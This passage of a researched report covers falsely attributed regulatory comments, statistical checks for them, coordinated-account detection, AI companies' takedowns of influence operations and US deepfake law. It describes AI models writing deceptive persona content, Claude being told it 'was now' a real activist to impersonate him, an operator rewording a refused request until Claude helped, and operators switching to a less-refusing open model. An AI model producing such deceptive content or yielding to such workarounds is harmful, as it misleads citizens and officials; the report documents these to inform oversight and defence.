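| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the docket hardly matters, so 299 answers are about as informative for 20 million comments as for 20,000. But finding one false name doesn't show how many there are. Estimating the share of false names to within ten percentage points can take about 96 answers, and to within five points about 384.

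The air quality district in southern California got five answers, and three of those people disowned their comments. That is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. If 15% of the names were false, three or more denials among five answers would occur about 2.5% of the time, and if 95% were false, three or fewer would be about as rare. For 20,000 emails, the interval runs from about 3,000 false names to 19,000.

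Even that wide range assumes that the five people who answered were typical of the 172 the district wrote to. If only 10% of the names were false, but people whose names had been misused were ten times as likely to reply, about 53% of the replies would be denials, which is close to what the district found.

Writing to more people would not fix this. At the district's response rate, getting 29 answers would take about 1,000 emails and getting 299 would take more than 10,000, and the people who answered might be just as unusual. It would be better to choose 100 people at random and pursue them by phone and letter until most had answered. If 80 answered and eight of them denied writing, between 8% and 28% of the 100 names would be false, whatever the other 20 would have said. Invented people would never answer calls or letters either, so an official should also record how many of the addresses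 and phone numbers don't exist.

In 2026, Bloomberg reporters examined almost 12,000 comments supporting a Labor Department proposal to open Americans' retirement savings to private equity and cryptocurrency. According to The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch*, the comments gave no email address, city or signature. Many of the names were unusual enough to trace through public records. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) reports that Bloomberg tried to reach dozens of people and found five cases in which the named person or their relatives said that person had not submitted the comment.

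Five cases show that some of the comments were false, but we can't estimate the share from them, because people with rare names are not a random sample and the accounts don't give the number who answered. Some of the evidence is unusually strong, because forgetting a signed form letter can't explain it. One comment from May carried the name of a woman who had died in December, and another carried the name of a woman who had died in 2024.

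### Timing and shared origin

The timing of the comments on retirement savings was also suspicious, since all of them arrived between April 29 and May 5. They followed five templates, down to the line breaks. The comments against the proposal, about 30,000 in all, were spread over the nine-week comment period, and almost all had varied wording and contact details.

A burst like this is a good reason to check those comments first, but it doesn't prove fraud or identify the organiser. Bloomberg asked more than two dozen investment firms, trade groups and advocacy organisations that supported the rule, and none said they knew who was behind the comments.

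An agency can answer that question from technical records if it keeps them. Messages may share an internet address, an account or an upload file, and such records led investigators to Media Bridge after the 2017 docket. Regulations.gov, where more than 200 US agencies post their proposed rules, has a channel for organisations to submit comments in bulk. This helps honest campaigns as well as investigators, because the agency knows which organisation to ask for proof of consent. The agency then has to check the proof, since the lead generators in 2017 had faked theirs.

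### Grouping messages by argument

Software can sort a large docket into groups before anyone contacts a sender. The simplest method compares wording. It breaks each letter into short overlapping phrases and calculates

Similarity = phrases in both letters / phrases in either letter

If two letters have 200 phrases each and share 180, they have 220 different phrases between them, and their similarity is 180/220, or 82%. Two letters that a model wrote separately from the same instructions might share only ten phrases. Their similarity would then be 10/390, or less than 3%, and a program that looks for near-copies would miss the connection.

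Spangher and colleagues used MinHash, a fast approximation of this method, to group near-copies among their federal comments. They then used a language model to extract 13.6 million separate claims from the groups. Sorting by claim can group letters that make the same point in different words.

Matching the claims to parts of the rules and to agencies' replies gave uneven results. One of the models in the process had an F1 score of 0.69, but it scored below 0.1 for six agencies with very few test examples. A stronger model then reviewed the likely matches, and people who checked samples from every stage found 95% of the labels correct. On the net neutrality docket, the whole process recovered 88% of the links between comments and replies that an earlier researcher had identified.

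Grouping comments by argument can't show whether the senders are real, but it can greatly reduce how many of them an official has to ask. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 comments are fabricated, and all of them are in a group of 1,200 that make the same argument. An official who samples the whole docket needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of finding a false name, but only two if the sample comes from that group. The official doesn't know in advance which group to suspect, but could sample 30 people from each of the largest groups.

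### Accounts that act together

On social platforms, investigators usually can't phone the person behind an account, but they can see what else the account has done. To find coordinated accounts, researchers record which links, hashtags and posts each account shares, and when, then connect pairs of accounts with unusually similar records. They give little weight to a shared link to a popular news story, because thousands of unconnected people post it, and much more to ten obscure links that both accounts posted within the same minute. They suspect coordination where they find clusters of strongly connected accounts. Rewording the posts does not hide connections based on links and timing.

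False alarms are hard to avoid because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. Among 10,000 accounts there are almost 50 million pairs. If unrelated accounts looked coordinated only once in every million pairs, chance would produce about 50 false connections, which could put up to 100 innocent accounts under suspicion. Requiring larger clusters removes many of these false connections but also misses small campaigns.

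Published error rates for such methods may be too low, because researchers often test the methods on accounts that a platform has already removed. If both the platform and the researchers missed a campaign, the error rate would not include it.

Accounts can also coordinate without deceiving anyone. Party volunteers who post the same link at an agreed time are coordinating, but they are real people and may be open about it. Platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. It is hard to establish from public posts that accounts are hiding this. Platforms can test for common control in ways outsiders can't, because they have private records such as the devices and phone numbers behind each account.

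### What agencies do now

The main American guidance on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments dates from June 2021, a month after New York's attorney general reported on the net neutrality comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, published it in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), and agencies do not have to follow it.

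The Conference recommends that agencies use software to group identical mass comments, and it lets them post one example as long as the reported total includes the rest. It also recommends that agencies label the computer-generated comments they can identify, and that those with their own comment websites consider a CAPTCHA or something similar. It says people who find their names on comments they didn't submit should be able to have them removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline. That remedy depends on the victims finding the comments themselves. The Conference does not recommend that agencies contact a sample of senders or make commenters prove who they are.

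It also suggests that organisers submit one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of copies. To count such comments, Regulations.gov let anyone who attached a file state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and added that number to the displayed total without checking it. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test of this on a public lands docket in July. The total went from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

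By then, reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants as a sign of public interest, although the agency had posted only about 165,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4, 2026, but has not corrected the old totals. A maintenance order for one aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that somebody inflated that number, but they can't think of another explanation.

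A gap between the two figures can also have an innocent explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency received 121,798 comments on a water rule and posted 2,095, probably because it posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. But while the loophole was open, an organiser who only wanted a large number to quote to reporters could get one without letters, names or a language model.

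Large dockets are becoming more common. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted an average of 46,000 published comments a year on Regulations.gov from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few dockets attract most of the comments, so an agency could reserve its more expensive checks for those.

Congress is considering the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026). As introduced in July 2026, the bill would require agencies to verify as far as possible that a human submitted each electronic comment. They would also have to label mass comments, say how many copies they received if they post only one, and adopt a policy on computer-generated comments. A House committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), and Legis1 reports that only Republicans voted for it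 and only Democrats against.

The introduced text would not require agencies to check whether the person named on a comment had agreed to it, so a human could submit one under a stolen name. Its definition of a computer-generated comment, one whose substance comes primarily from software, could also cover an honest letter that a constituent asked a chatbot to write.

The Administrative Conference has started a project on how agencies process comments, including their use of AI, and asked for public views in October 2026. The Conference's members will consider the results in December 2027 or June 2028, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026).

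### The dispute over identity checks

A stricter system would make every commenter prove their identity, much as the South Coast district has considered making commenters prove they are human. The usual objection is that this would stop real people from commenting. In 2021, while the Conference was drafting its guidance, the American campaign group Free Press published a statement that warned against treating comments from the general public like fraudulent ones. According to the statement, open participation is especially important for communities of color because harmful policy changes affect them more.

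Requiring identification might deter some people from commenting on rules that affect them. For example, a 2026 Census Bureau proposal would exclude undocumented immigrants from the population count that determines how many seats each state gets in Congress. Immigrants without legal status have an obvious interest in that rule, but they also have good reason not to show the government identification. The agency could promise to keep names out of the public docket, but that would only help commenters who trust it.

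Identity checks can therefore distort a count as well as correct it. Suppose 5,000 real people support a rule and 5,000 oppose it, and an organiser adds 1,000 fabricated comments in support. Without a check, the count is 6,000 to 5,000, or about 55% in support. A strict check removes the fabricated comments, but if it also deters 30% of the opponents and none of the supporters, the count becomes 5,000 to 3,500, or about 59% in support, which is further from the true figure of 50%.

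Richard Pierce, a senior fellow of the Conference, would avoid the problem by not counting comments. In a statement attached to the 2021 guidance, he argues that mass and fake comments have a single cause, the mistaken belief that rulemaking is a vote. Agencies have to base rules on evidence, and the soundness of an analysis doesn't depend on who sends it. The Labor Department said similarly of the comments on retirement savings that it looks at the substance of a comment, not at who sent it or how many people agree.

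Some agencies already accept comments without names. The SEC's form for comments on a proposal about shareholder votes, *Submit Comments on S7-2026-32*, lists a commenter who gives no name as "Anonymous". If an agency really ignores how many comments it receives, an organiser gains nothing with that agency by borrowing 12,000 names, though a large total may still impress reporters.

Nina Mendelson, another senior fellow, thinks Pierce's position leaves too much out. Under the law, the public may submit "data, views, or arguments", and many rules depend on values as well as evidence. Mendelson cites the Coast Guard, which abandoned a plan for live-fire practice zones in the Great Lakes after failing to anticipate how strongly people would object. A large number of comments can alert an agency to such resistance, even though it doesn't measure public opinion. Identity can matter too, since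 a comment about accessible bathrooms is more informative if a wheelchair user really wrote it.

Pierce's reply works best for technical questions, where nobody needs to know who found the error in a cost estimate. Where a comment relies on personal experience, an agency can check only the few accounts it intends to rely on. Legislators also need to know how many of their constituents care about an issue, but they don't have to demand identification from everyone who writes. If one in ten of 20,000 senders used a false name, an office that gets answers from 30 of them, chosen at random, before a vote has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false name, and the other senders don't have to prove anything.

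## What platforms and AI companies have taken down

Social platforms and AI companies can sometimes act before a fabricated comment reaches an agency by closing the accounts of the people who run the campaign, which they call a takedown. Their reports from 2025 and 2026 describe dozens of covert political operations, most of which used AI.

### What each company can see

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes networks of accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour because they deceive people about who is speaking, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). It applies this rule to foreign and domestic networks, whatever they post. Meta's private records include internet addresses and the currency used to buy ads. After a takedown, Meta watches for new accounts connected to the old ones. But it can't see the prompts behind a post if the operator used another company's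 model.

OpenAI and Anthropic can see prompts, drafts, login details and any documents a customer uploads. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this often lets the company catch an operation while it is still being prepared. Operators can also be frank about what they are doing, as when one in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

An AI company can't see where a message goes once the operator copies it out of the chatbot, so investigators have to search social media for posts that match the model's output. Banning the operator doesn't remove those posts, which only the platform can take down. The operator can also open another account, and the one in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

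Companies exchange tips because each sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. Accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users promoted its articles on social media. Acting on information from OpenAI, Meta removed 15 accounts and nine Pages. The operation looked negligible on Meta's platforms, with about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram, but OpenAI found that its Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each.

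### Political clients and invented citizens

In early 2025, thousands of short comments on TikTok and Facebook praised the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., or attacked his vice-president, Sara Duterte. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) connects them to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operators used ChatGPT to analyse political posts, suggest themes for replies and write comments of up to ten words on each theme. They also ran five TikTok channels that promoted the president, and dozens of other accounts commented on the videos.

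There is good evidence that the campaign was a commercial operation, because OpenAI could read the sales pitches that ChatGPT wrote for it. The evidence about who paid is weaker, since OpenAI presumes that there was a client but doesn't name one. Comm&Sense had not answered a request for comment when the Inquirer published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*.

Anthropic found a similar operation in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. One person ordered tweets in batches of 50 and told Claude, Anthropic's model, to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. The person also used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no sign of government involvement and doesn't know which organisation was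 responsible.

In Bangladesh, the operator who admitted that the news was fake was trying to help the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. A program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The operator turned this material into videos for rural supporters with limited literacy.

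An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a more elaborate service for Malaysian politics. It used census data and millions of voter records to plan messages for all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The company used Claude to help build the software and to rewrite stories for a fake news site. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

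Each of these four campaigns clearly favoured one side, but neither company has shown that a politician or party paid for any of them.

Foreign operators also pretend to be local citizens. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people, probably employees of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, who posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Meta removed a network run from Iran whose operators claimed to be activists, students and graphic designers in American cities.

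In 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas for paying clients. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when they should comment, like or share. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that they engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but this doesn't show that they persuaded anyone. Infosecurity Magazine adds that none of the content went viral. The political content resembled that of government campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm that governments were behind it.

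Meta later removed a larger network for hire, based in Israel, with 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts. The network's automated accounts posted relevant AI-written comments under its own posts to make the posts look popular and spread further. A small group of these accounts also commented on the New York mayoral campaign.

ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state, used surveys to fabricate public opinion. It worked with a Russian public relations firm to poll people under the name of a made-up Moldovan research institute, often with leading questions, and advertised the results as statistics. Some respondents may well have been real, which would make such a campaign hard to expose by checking names.

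### Imitated politicians and activists

None of these companies seems to have reported a model fine-tuned to write as a political party. ANO Dialog supported the Strong Armenia party before Armenia's June 2026 election, but it used invented people and media brands instead of posing as the party. Another Russian network ran Telegram channels that impersonated prominent Ukrainian politicians. Meta doesn't say whether a language model wrote the channels' posts.

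The clearest case of personal imitation involved an Iranian activist, and Anthropic traced it to people connected with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. They had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, told it that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

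In Shi and colleagues' experiment, prompted models usually failed to fool acquaintances, but the participants knew they might be talking to a machine. The activist's contacts had no such warning, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them became suspicious.

Another operation targeted the UN Human Rights Council, and Anthropic attributes it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator had Claude write testimony for two people to give to the council. The testimony didn't mention the Emirates, and the operator used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. The tactic resembles sending politicians fabricated letters from constituents, but here the intended audience was diplomats and the fabrications were witness testimony. Anthropic's summary describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, but in its detailed account the company says it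 can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

### How far the campaigns reached

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One up to Category Six. Category One operations stay within one community on one platform. Category Two operations appear on several platforms but don't spread among real people, and Category Four operations have reached mainstream media.

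OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one Category Four case, an astroturfing campaign in Argentina. Its operators defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest there. They generated articles about the case and then comments replying to them, and one set of instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers. The campaign received its rating because regional news sites published some of the articles.

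OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two cases. One, a Russian operation in Latin America, received the highest rating. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that it was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. The operators ran a fake research centre and used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the centre's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. In the other case, Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

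The table gives the main cases, with domestic politics and invented citizens first. The dates are those of the companies' reports.

| Reported | Operator | Target | What AI produced | Accounts | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, OpenAI | Marketing firm in the Philippines | Philippines | Short comments for the president | 5 channels, dozens of commenters | Category Two |
| September 2026, Anthropic | One person, probably in Kenya | Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | Not given | Category One |
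| September 2026, Anthropic | One person in Bangladesh | Bangladesh | False news for an opposition party | 29 on Claude; social accounts not given | Category Three |
| September 2026, Anthropic | Technology company in Istanbul | Malaysia | Software, rewritten news, false dossiers | About 1,000 on X | Category Two |
| June 2026, OpenAI | Probably a private Chinese company | United States and overseas Chinese | Comments from invented Americans | Not given | Category One |
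| August 2026, Meta | People in Iran | United States | Some of the political posts | 35 | 79,400 followers on Instagram |
| August 2026, Meta | Firm for hire in Israel | Eight countries | Comments in bulk | 1,259 and 4 Pages | 248,000 followers on Instagram, 32,500 on Facebook |
| August 2026, Meta | ANO Dialog, Russia | Armenia and its diaspora | Photos and videos of invented people | 38 and 13 Pages | 10,400 followers on Instagram, 9,600 on Facebook |
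| April 2025, Anthropic | Commercial operation | Many countries | Comments, and decisions to like or share | Over 100 | Approached tens of thousands of accounts |
| September 2026, Anthropic | Advertising agency in France | Six continents | At least 8,913 articles | About 320 on X | Category Two |
| February 2026, OpenAI | Network with a for-hire member in Pakistan | Argentina | Articles and comments | 6 Pages; others not given | Low Category Four |
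| October 2026, OpenAI | Russian operators | Latin America | Internal reports, fake leaked documents | Not given | Category Five |

Follower counts are hard to interpret. A follower may never see a particular post, and some followers may be fake, especially in a network like the Israeli one, which used automated accounts to make its posts look popular.

Engagement is a better measure, and it was usually very low. None of the Philippine comments that OpenAI found had more than nine likes, replies or shares, and most had none. A Chinese police unit recorded making more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments.

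A comparison by OpenAI suggests that a post's audience depends more on the account that publishes it than on its text. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. A language model makes it easy to write posts for a thousand new accounts, but those accounts start without an audience.

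That is less reassuring for officials, because an operator can deceive a legislator by letter without having any followers. Sending 20,000 fabricated emails to one board would rank near the bottom of the Breakout Scale unless someone could show that the emails had influenced the board's decision. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the October cases, where false stories placed with established news outlets seem to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did.

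### Operators who run their own models

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included using fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints that appeared to come from foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

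According to the user's other reports, teams in one Chinese province experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, open-weight models that they ran themselves. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it found posts on several sites with a hashtag that the user's report mentioned. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone sent the emails to politicians.

OpenAI learned of these models only because somebody who knew about them used ChatGPT to polish reports. If that person had used a downloaded copy of Qwen, neither OpenAI nor Qwen's developers would have seen the reports.

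Outside researchers can sometimes find such operations from their posts. In 2024 a team at Clemson University described 686 accounts on X that supported Donald Trump and other Republican candidates. The operators first used OpenAI's models, then switched to a modified version of the open-weight model Llama 3 that was less likely to refuse requests. The researchers could still find the accounts because posts on X are public, unlike emails to legislators.

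Many operators still use commercial models despite the risk of exposure. The Chinese company that invented American personas used ChatGPT to criticise American AI, and OpenAI says it doesn't know why the company didn't use a Chinese model.

### What the companies' rules forbid

Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour prohibits networks of fake accounts, whether people or chatbots write the posts. A real supporter can post a chatbot's draft without breaking this rule. Political ads have further rules. One network tried to avoid them by attracting followers with patriotic ads that weren't openly political and then showing those followers political posts.

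OpenAI's written rules are broader. Before the 2024 elections, the company barred developers from building applications for political campaigning or lobbying, and from making chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates. Its October 2025 usage policies still prohibited campaigning and lobbying, along with impersonation and election interference. Read literally, they would stop a charity from using ChatGPT to draft a letter for its real supporters to send. The operations in OpenAI's reports all involved deception, so there is little sign that it enforces the ban on campaigning and lobbying that strictly.

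Anthropic narrowed its broad ban on campaigning and lobbying content in September 2025. It now allows political writing and policy research, and prohibits uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The new rule better distinguishes honest advocacy from fabricated support, but it is harder to enforce from prompts alone, because a request for 50 letters could come from a group with 50 willing supporters or from one with none.

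Models enforce some of these rules by refusing requests, with mixed results. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them. In the Malaysian case, Claude recognised one document as political defamation and refused to help, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued the project.

### What the record leaves out

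These reports describe only the operations that companies caught and decided to publish. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so the number of cases doesn't show how common such operations are. The reports may also understate how many people such campaigns reach, because a campaign stopped early will have a small audience and successful campaigns that nobody noticed won't appear in them.

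Meta found every network in its August 2026 report through behaviour, technical evidence or connections between accounts. All the networks used some form of generative AI, although in some cases that may have been little more than a profile photo. Meta concludes that its methods still work against operations that use AI, but it can't count the networks it missed.

The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI depends on new data centres, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a Chinese campaign against them. Its report acknowledges that concern about energy prices is genuine and that the campaign had little effect. A reader could still conclude that opposition to data centres is largely foreign, but a few posts with almost no audience aren't evidence of that.

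The largest gap for officials is that emails and web-form comments never pass through a social platform, so Meta could not have found the South Coast emails however good its methods were. An AI company might see the letters if the organiser used its model, but a request for thousands of them might not look suspicious, because a firm that sells advocacy software has an ordinary reason to make one. Of these cases, only the plan to email Japanese politicians involved fabricated letters to legislators, and it came to light by accident.

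### Whether reporting has grown

AI companies were publishing more about influence operations by late 2026. Anthropic's first threat report, in spring 2025, had one such case, and its September 2026 report had nine. OpenAI published reports in February, June and October 2025, and in February, June, August and October 2026, though the individual reports have become shorter. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten cases of all kinds, the February 2026 report covered seven, and the next three covered one or two each.

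Meta lists a report on influence networks for each quarter through the first quarter of 2025, then a combined one for the next two quarters, and it now publishes twice a year. Its latest report came out on August 27, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026). It describes at least a dozen networks, so fewer reports have not obviously meant fewer cases. By comparison, the *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* counts 214 operations in 71 Meta reports from April 2018 to the end of 2025, or about three per report.

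Longer gaps make the reports less useful during a campaign. Meta removed a Russian network that targeted Hungary before the country's spring 2026 election, but its August report on the network came months after the vote.

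## What campaign and lobbying disclosure laws cover

Platforms and AI companies can close an organiser's account, but it takes a law to fine the organiser or make them name a client. Two test cases help to show how far existing laws reach. In the first, someone publishes a statement in a political party's voice that the party did not write. In the second, an organiser sends officials 20,000 letters in the names of constituents who did not write them. Both cases involve only text, all of it written by a language model.

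Most recent laws on AI in politics deal with fake pictures and voices, so they don't cover fabricated grassroots campaigns or language models that imitate political parties. Older laws against fraud and impersonation cover more, although they don't mention AI.

### Writing in another party's name

The American rule that best fits the party statement dates from the 1970s. The Federal Election Commission's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that candidates and their agents may not purport to speak, write or act for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. Because the ban includes writing, it applies to plain text.

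In July 2023 the campaign group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance law, for a rule on AI, but the commission declined to write one in September 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*, the commission described the existing ban as "technology neutral" and confirmed that it covers AI-generated communications. That interpretation took effect on September 26, 2024.

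The ban doesn't apply to most people who might publish such a statement. It covers a rival candidate's staff, but not someone with no link to a campaign, unless they also use the party's name to raise money. The statement must also damage the party. Sean Cooksey, who chaired the commission in 2024, quoted a law firm's comment that the provision "is not a general false statements prohibition". A candidate who uses their own name to post a fake video of an opponent probably doesn't break the ban, because the candidate isn't claiming to speak for the opponent's campaign.

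Federal law also requires paid ads that call for a candidate's election or defeat to state who paid for them, but this requirement doesn't apply to an individual who posts the fake statement for free.

### State laws on AI in election advertising

Congress has set no standard for political deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's appearance, voice or conduct. About 31 states regulate them, and at least 28 of those require some disclosure of AI-generated content, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by Walker.

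Whether these laws cover a written statement depends on their definitions. California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, applied only to "audio or visual media". Minnesota's definition is broader and includes "any technological representation of speech or conduct", which might cover a fabricated written quotation. But the fake must seem to show an individual, so the same text might be a crime in Minnesota if it carried a politician's name but lawful if it carried only the party's.

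Montana's law applies to AI-generated content that "depicts a candidate or political party" with intent to injure their reputation or deceive a voter, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Such an ad must carry a disclaimer within 60 days of an election. The disclaimer's required wording refers to an image, audio or video, so the law probably doesn't cover plain text.

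None of these laws covers the 20,000 letters, which don't depict a candidate and needn't concern an election. Many of the letters would also fall outside the periods when the laws apply. Texas restricts deepfakes for 30 days before an election, and Minnesota for 90 days, with further periods around party conventions and absentee voting. The South Coast board voted on gas heaters in June of a year with no general election.

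### What the courts have done

California's AB 2839 banned deceptive AI-generated portrayals of candidates that were likely to harm their reputations or electoral chances. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, sued to challenge the law in September 2024. That July, he had posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Judge John Mendez ruled for Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs on August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California, 2025). The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, describes an injunction in the case as barring the state from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs.

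Earlier that month Mendez had also struck down AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported. He based that ruling on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California asked an appeals court in January 2026 to restore AB 2655, and MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* describes the opposition from X and other plaintiffs. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled yet. By August 2026, California's legislators were trying again to regulate AI in campaigns, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026).

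In January 2026, a federal judge struck down a Hawaii law under which people could be jailed for sharing deceptive AI-generated election content without a prominent disclaimer. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the judge thought the state had less restrictive options, such as teaching voters to recognise fakes.

In Montana, a political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that on September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters blocked enforcement of the law against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, which freed them to run their planned ads in the general election. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* notes that the order protects only those plaintiffs, because the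 Supreme Court has limited how far such injunctions can extend. Montana can still enforce the law against anyone else, who could then raise the same objection.

Minnesota's law is still in force, though no court has upheld it on the merits. Kohls challenged it with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without its parody label. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints the appeals court's decision of February 9. The court found that Kohls could not sue because a video labelled as parody isn't realistic enough to count as a deepfake. Franson could sue, but she had waited 16 months to challenge a law she had voted for, so the court refused to suspend the law while her case continued.

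X is challenging the Minnesota law separately. A judge ruled in December 2025 that the company lacked standing (Goldman, 2025, *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*). X amended its complaint, and the state has asked the court to dismiss the amended version too, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The court is holding Franson's case for possible coordination with X's.

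### The free speech objection

American courts give political speech more protection than almost any other kind, and that protection covers many lies. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim to have won a military medal, because a statement doesn't lose protection just for being false. The government usually has to show something more, such as a victim who relied on the lie and lost money.

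Mendez first found that AB 2839 treated speech differently according to its content, because it applied only to certain election topics. It also punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, and placed lighter requirements on candidates and broadcasters than on satirists. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must have a compelling reason for it and use the least restrictive means available.

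California met the first part of that test, because Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in preventing the harm. But he found that the state had hardly considered milder measures, such as fact-checking, public education or existing defamation laws. AB 2839 also allowed anyone who received a fake to sue over it, even if it had not harmed them.

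California replied that its law covered only fakes that a reasonable person would take for real, so it did not apply to true satire. But people had taken some of the plaintiffs' satire for real, and the state had said earlier in the case that a voter could have believed the Harris video.

California also argued that satirists could add a disclaimer, much as campaigns must disclose their funders. Mendez answered that the required text would often fill the whole screen and "kill the joke". That objection is weaker for a party statement that contains no joke, but a judge who applied strict scrutiny to every compelled disclosure could still reject a disclaimer requirement.

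Perhaps the best argument for such laws is that corrections arrive too late. An expert for California called political deepfakes "sticky" and said they spread too quickly for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X's users add corrections to posts. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) recounts that Minnesota lost some of its evidence on this question when the judge threw out a misinformation expert's declaration because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented.

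Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. A state could ban lies about when, where or how to vote, ban false speech that actually intimidates voters, or let only harmed candidates sue. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), which supported the state, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials. Mendez noted that EPIC conceded AB 2839 went further than those laws.

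The comparison works better for the 20,000 letters. Putting a real person's name on a letter without permission harms an identifiable person, and a law can prohibit it without referring to the letter's topic or opinion. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets since 1995, but signing a letter with a neighbour's name is different from leaving it unsigned. The party statement is harder to regulate because it is closer to the parody that courts have protected.

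### Automated calls and bots

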